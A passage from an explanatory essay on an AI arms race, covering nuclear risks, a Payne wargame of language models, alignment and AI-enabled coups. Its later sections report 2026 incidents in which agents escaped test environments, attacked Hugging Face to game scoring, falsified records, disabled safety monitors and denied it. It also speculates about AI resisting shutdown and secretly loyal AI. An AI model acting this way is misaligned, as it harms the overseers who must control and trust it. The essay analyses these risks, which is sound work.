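North Korea and perhaps Pakistan have more reason than the larger powers to fear for their arsenals, so they might be more tempted to automate them. The first dangerous reaction to American or Chinese AGI could therefore come from a country that wasn't in the race.

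The argument is plausible but largely untested. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to support even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, and he writes about AI built for specific tasks, not AGI. The Soviet case also complicates the argument. When Perimeter reportedly went into service in the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. Its leaders seem to have feared losing their ability to give orders more than losing their weapons, so confidence in the command system probably matters as much as confidence in submarines and silos.

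Horowitz expects armed forces to trust AI too much when it is new, too little after the first disappointments, and eventually about the right amount. Overconfidence leads to automation bias, in which people accept a machine's answer over their own judgement. In one experiment he describes, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid hadn't flagged, and followed its advice even when their other instruments, which were fully reliable, contradicted it.

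A further weakness of an AI warning system is that engineers would have to train it on simulations, because there have been no nuclear missile attacks to learn from. A race would make these problems worse by pushing governments to use new systems when they understand them least.

### What have governments promised?

Horowitz lists the United States, China, Britain and France as having stated that they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal and has historically used the most automation, is not on the list. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep "a human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Congress called for the same in a defence law for 2025. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the November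 2024 agreement between President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping as evidence of a growing international consensus.

These promises are easy to make, since leaders want to keep the decision for themselves anyway. AI Frontiers points out that under Chinese rules only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi, can order a nuclear launch. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. The study might have missed secret projects, but Beijing shows little sign of wanting to let AI decide whether to launch.

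The risks that arise before a leader decides are harder to address. A human in the loop may question a warning, as Petrov did, or may approve whatever the screen shows. Most of the promises also barely cover "left of launch" operations, which try to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off, for example by hacking them. An article in The New Republic argues that public debate has neglected this danger. A president could keep full control of American nuclear weapons while AI searched Chinese command systems for weaknesses. If China discovered the intrusion during a crisis, it might conclude that a disarming strike had begun.

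### Could automated forces start a "flash war"?

Miles Brundage, in the same collection on the AGI race as Fearon, warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate faster than leaders can intervene. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading programs had reacted to one another's sales. Prices began to recover after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but no similar institution could pause two hostile armies.

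Suppose a border patrol of two drones opens fire by mistake, and each side's software answers every attack with one and a half times as many drones. After 15 replies, an attack involves almost 900 drones. This takes about two weeks at one reply a day, which gives the two presidents time to talk, but only two and a half minutes at one reply every ten seconds. If each side instead answered with only 80 percent of the force used against it, the fighting would die out after the two sides had sent about ten drones in total, however fast the machines reacted. Commanders can reduce the danger by choosing cautious rules, although they might not want to if they feared that the enemy's rules were aggressive.

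A conventional flash war could become nuclear if autonomous weapons hit radars, satellites or command posts that also serve nuclear forces. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar in 2024 and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia still had its silos and submarines. The attacks were also weeks or months apart, whereas the leading country's robots might hit many such targets in an hour.

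In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues the opposite, that AI could steady a crisis by giving leaders better information. Horowitz describes how software that detected a launch sooner might give leaders more time to think, making a panicked decision less likely. According to a guest on a Lawfare podcast, supporters of military AI similarly argue that it could pick out real threats and suggest options when a president has almost no time. The guest replies that in several Cold War near misses, automated systems failed and people had to step in.

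Both could be right at different times. Better information would help most when it showed that no attack was under way. But if it showed the leading country exactly where its rival's launchers were, the rival would have more to fear, even though the leading country would have less.

According to AI Frontiers, missiles that manoeuvre at hypersonic speed are a more immediate problem. They could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide by flying around sensors. Submarines near a coast already pose much the same problem.

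### Did an AI error almost cause a war with China?

CNN reported in September 2026 that American forces had made plans that spring, during the war with Iran, to act on a false intelligence report produced using AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

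The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays more of CNN's account, which relied on four unnamed sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to write the report. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the evidence. One source said the report had "almost started a war".

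Sam Biddle goes further in his Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026), writing that the incident could have led to human extinction. His article and the other press accounts rest on CNN's reporting. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying. These accounts describe a boarding that officials called off, which is serious but several steps short of nuclear war. None of them describes either country putting nuclear forces on alert.

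The United States made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993. It accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and the ship spent weeks at sea before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but nobody fought. If CNN's account of the chatbot incident is accurate, the promises about human control leave a gap. People made every decision and caught the mistake, but they had nearly used force because of a false claim that AI had generated.

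### What happened when language models played nuclear crises?

In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study at King's College London, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew about the replacement.

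| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or beyond | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or beyond | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These are shares of the games each model played. They imply that at least one side reached the tactical level in at least 16 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from simulated accidents after it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

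GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. It reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of those with a time limit. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of each scenario. Still, a rival that expected the leader's advantage to become decisive by a certain date would also face a deadline. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

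An AI Frontiers article objects that Payne's study concerns a situation no government would create, because no political leader would let a machine make the most important decision of his life or follow its advice against his own judgement. The article also says the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 percent of the time. In Payne's paper, that figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and threats.

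The games have other limits. Simulated leaders have no family at risk in a nuclear strike. Every game ended with a winner, which may have discouraged compromise, and 21 games are too few to estimate rates precisely. Payne also had no human players for comparison, though he cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. His results are a good reason not to use such models as crisis advisers without much more testing, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a real war is.

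The objection that leaders won't obey a machine is strong for launching nuclear weapons, but weaker for the many smaller machine judgements that reach a leader as facts. In CNN's account, a chatbot's false claim about the Chinese ship's cargo had already made boarding look necessary, so the military didn't need the chatbot to recommend it.

### More warheads and fewer treaties

The race is taking place as limits on nuclear weapons disappear. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Each government now has to rely more on its own intelligence to estimate the other's arsenal, and could more easily overestimate it, as the United States did in the "missile gap" scare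 of the late 1950s.

Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, Russia and China are all modernising their arsenals. He says they want to deploy more strategic weapons and to have tactical weapons that would be "more usable" in a regional war. He was still calling for new restraints in September 2026.

No treaty has ever limited the size of China's nuclear arsenal. According to Liang (2026), China repeated in a November 2025 policy paper that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires and will never use them first. American intelligence agencies say China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. Because silos are so exposed, these missiles give China a stronger reason to launch when warned of an attack, although an attacker would also have to use many warheads against them. China suspended nuclear arms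 control talks with the United States in July 2024, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026 doesn't replace those talks.

Horowitz proposes more modest agreements that wouldn't require anyone to give up weapons. One, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, would cover incidents between autonomous systems. The 1972 agreement set rules for American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft operating close to each other. Under the new one, two rival governments could tell each other where they were using autonomous systems and explain an accident before the other side treated it as an attack. This would work only if a government could quickly find out why its machine had opened fire, and if its rival believed the explanation.

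## Would the winner control its own machines?

The leading country would gain from a robot army only if the army obeyed it. The AI running the robots might pursue aims its makers never intended, or it might obey a few people who used it against the rest of the country. A careful government could reduce both risks, but a race would give it less time to do so and more reason to work in secret.

### Why might AI pursue the wrong aims?

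The alignment problem is the difficulty of making AI pursue the intended aims. Developers train AI partly by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure. Rendall and colleagues explain that the score only stands in for what people want, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to raise it. If an army rewarded an AI commander for every enemy vehicle it reported destroyed, the AI could earn the reward by falsifying reports instead of destroying vehicles.

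Training also shows what an AI does but not why. Many aims could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour in a war. More testing helps only up to a point, because leading AI systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

The AI could be dangerous without being conscious or hating people. It could achieve almost any aim more easily if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, so even an AI with a harmless aim might resist its operators. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that it is getting easier to build AI that knows what people want, but that making sure it cares is harder.

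Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large threat to humanity's survival or that it posed none.

### Would a race weaken safety work?

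Developers can build AGI faster if they don't stop to make it safe. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to take time and money away from safety research, discourage American and Chinese researchers from working together on it, and keep the risks out of public debate.

Brundage thought commercial competition was already having this effect in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a safety policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepted that better procedures explained some of the change, but pointed out that companies were still releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

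Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that moving quickly but thoughtfully might be safer than a long period of uncertainty. The sooner armed forces can test AI, the sooner they can learn how it fails and agree on what to do when it does. She also wants countries to be open about their progress, but a government hoping for a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep its progress secret.

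People who favour racing often reply that a race is dangerous mainly when it is close. Aschenbrenner argues that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of that lead for extra safety work during an intelligence explosion.

Suppose a full programme of safety work takes 12 months and steadily cuts the risk of losing control from 20 percent to 2 percent.

| Lead over the rival | Safety work possible before the rival catches up | Remaining risk | Lead left over |
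|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 17% | None |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9.5% | None |
| 24 months | All 12 months | 2% | 12 months |

A leader with a comfortable margin can therefore be much more cautious than close competitors can. But if a country is seven months ahead and spends all seven months on safety, it has no lead left to use for building weapons, unless its rival stops to do the same safety work.

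The leading country also has to be willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration says it is pursuing "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. When Zilan Qian questioned people in Washington, they couldn't say how large a lead would be enough, so even a country far ahead might not feel comfortable slowing down.

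Katzke and Futerman doubt that a decisive lead would leave much time for caution. They argue that the very fast progress needed for such a lead is also the hardest kind to control. Methods that worked on one generation of AI might fail on a far more capable successor, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. The leading country could slow down, but it would give up the speed that produced its advantage.

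### Why would a failure be hard to reverse?

A country at war could not withdraw faulty AI as easily as a company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, because switching off its army might mean losing the war. Its leaders could feel forced to keep using AI they no longer trusted. If robots had replaced most of its soldiers, the country would have few people to fall back on. The US Army can put a recruit through basic training in ten weeks, but an officer usually serves for more than 15 years before commanding a battalion.

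The problem would be worse if AI also ran the factories. The same AI might design and build the next generation of robots and pass its faults on to them. Engineers who discovered the problem would need other factories, and people who still knew how to run them, before they could replace the army.

A superintelligent AI might also stop anyone from switching it off. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could spread copies of itself over the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It might also offer to help a weaker foreign government dominate the world. People who feared losing control would have a reason to shut the AI down early, which would give an AI that predicted this a reason to act first.

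Katzke and Futerman point out that the potential damage from losing control of AI grows with its military value, though they take no position on how likely such a loss is. AI that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the country that built it.

### What did AI agents do in 2026?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little or no human involvement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

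METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. People had previously thought that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

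Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. One agent organised much of the effort by giving hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents also falsified parts of their own records, though METR saw this only on a small scale. At least one agent refused to take part after concluding that the activity was malicious, according to the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

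METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential details from their report. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and the agents were often unreliable. A commenter on LessWrong criticised OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of independence that American plane crash investigators have. METR wants outside researchers to look for the root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data.

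In August, Britain's AI Security Institute also reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its tests, and that one had tried to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new reporting system (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

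By mid-October OpenAI's list of incidents had grown to 19, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. In one, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. In another, an agent took 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had refused it access. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI found or published them months later.

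OpenAI also reported that two agents doing internal programming jobs in October had switched off or removed software that watched for misbehaviour. One of them then denied it. "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior," the company said, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that, in the case of the Hugging Face attack, training may have rewarded successful cheating, because a scoring program that misses the cheating still gives the reward. Nobody has confirmed this hypothesis.

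### What do these incidents tell us about military AI?

The incidents weaken the assumption that a government could control its AI just by telling it where to stop. Agents exceeded limits they knew about, many cooperated without permission, and their developer sometimes took months to notice. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve the problem.

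But none of these incidents involved a weapon, and the agents were not trying to seize power. In the Hugging Face case, they were trying to pass a test. The agents also worked on computer networks, where they had a wide choice of actions. A small program that steers a drone towards a vehicle has far fewer ways to exceed its orders, so the incidents are more relevant to AI that would plan operations, manage supplies or write software for an army.

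They also don't show how often military AI would disobey. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found agents exceeding their authority in 19.2 percent of thousands of test runs. At that rate, ten independent missions would have an 88 percent chance of at least one violation. An army would presumably demand a much lower rate before using such a system. But even at one violation per million missions, 1.5 million robots each carrying out one mission a day would commit one or two violations daily.

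Armies survive disobedience by human soldiers, but robots pose a greater danger because they might all disobey at once, either through shared faulty software or by organising themselves, as the agents did in July. An army could limit this danger by using different software in different units and restricting communication between them, but it would lose some of the coordination that made the robots attractive.

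### Why have rulers needed soldiers?

Perfectly obedient robots would create the opposite problem. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators have always needed soldiers to use force for them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of these people refuse, the ruler loses power. Replacing them with robots that obeyed one person would remove that check.

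If a coup needs 20 commanders and each independently has a 90 percent chance of cooperating, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. A plotter who controlled the robots directly would not need the commanders.

Soldiers have often refused at decisive moments.

| Place and year | What soldiers did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Petrograd, 1917 | Troops who had fired on crowds mutinied the next day | The tsar abdicated within a week |
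| Algiers, 1961 | Many French conscripts refused to follow generals who had rebelled against President de Gaulle | The revolt collapsed within days |
| Beijing, 1989 | General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters | The government sent other troops, who killed hundreds of people or more |
| Moscow, 1991 | The KGB's elite Alpha unit did not storm the Russian parliament building | The coup collapsed after three days |
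| Seoul, 2024 | Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out of parliament | Lawmakers voted against martial law, which ended after about six hours |

As in Beijing, one refusal achieves little if the ruler can find someone else to carry out the order. Soldiers also don't always refuse for moral reasons. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, because they don't want to fight one another. Each soldier's decision therefore depends on what he expects the others to do, and a plotter who looks likely to win may quickly gain support. But plotters still have to persuade people, and they can fail.

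Davidson and colleagues don't expect governments to build armies of blindly obedient robots by default, since lawmakers and the public would object. They worry more about what might happen under pressure. For example, a head of state might insist during a crisis that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Developers might then train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict.

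A company's leaders could also build AI with a secret loyalty to them. Developers would find this very hard today without colleagues noticing. But if AI did the research, one secretly loyal generation could build the next, until the armed forces bought a version that passed all their tests. The plotters might not need the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

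### Could safeguards replace a soldier's refusal?

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also want developers to let independent teams search the AI for secret loyalties, protect it against tampering by company executives, and share information about what it can do. They say governments should buy military AI from several companies and make sure no single person directs enough of it to seize power.

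Buying from several companies could make it much less likely that most of a robot army is secretly disloyal. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of selling disloyal robots. If one company supplies the whole army, there is a 5 percent chance that all of it is disloyal. With four equal suppliers and independent risks, the chance that at least three quarters of the army is disloyal falls to about 0.05 percent. But the chance that some of it is disloyal rises to about 19 percent, so the loyal robots would have to be ready to stop the others. The benefit would shrink if all four companies copied the same AI.

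Robots that refused illegal orders might protect a democracy better than soldiers do, because nobody could bribe them or threaten their families. But they would have to judge whether an order was legal, perhaps in a constitutional crisis in which courts and politicians disagreed. They would usually know less about the situation than a human officer, and someone could feed them false news. A government worried about losing control would also hesitate to build robots that could overrule it, even if they did so for good reasons.

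A determined leader might remove many of these safeguards before attempting a coup. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but reply that a leader can't remove all of them alone, and that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw an easy opportunity. Even powerful people have a reason to support the safeguards, since someone else might seize power. In a race, though, each safeguard would take time and let more people see the project.

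### Who would have won?

If the AI escaped human control, the country that built it would not be the winner. Its robots might defeat a rival first, but its government couldn't decide what they did afterwards. The same AI would probably endanger the rival too. Brundage therefore thinks that neither the United States nor China has an interest in the other losing control entirely, and that this could be a basis for shared safety standards. A partial failure would be less disastrous. If the AI sometimes ignored its limits or falsified its reports, the country might still be stronger than its rivals, but it would be afraid to use its army fully.

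After a coup, the country could still be a decisive military superpower. Foreign governments that had to obey it might care little who gave the orders. But its own citizens would lose their say in how it used that power, and the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory in the race could destroy American democracy in this way, even though the victory was supposed to defend it.

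Someone who used AI to seize power might not keep it for long. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the coup's leader would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. The coup would have removed the soldiers and officials who might have stopped an AI with hidden aims of its own.
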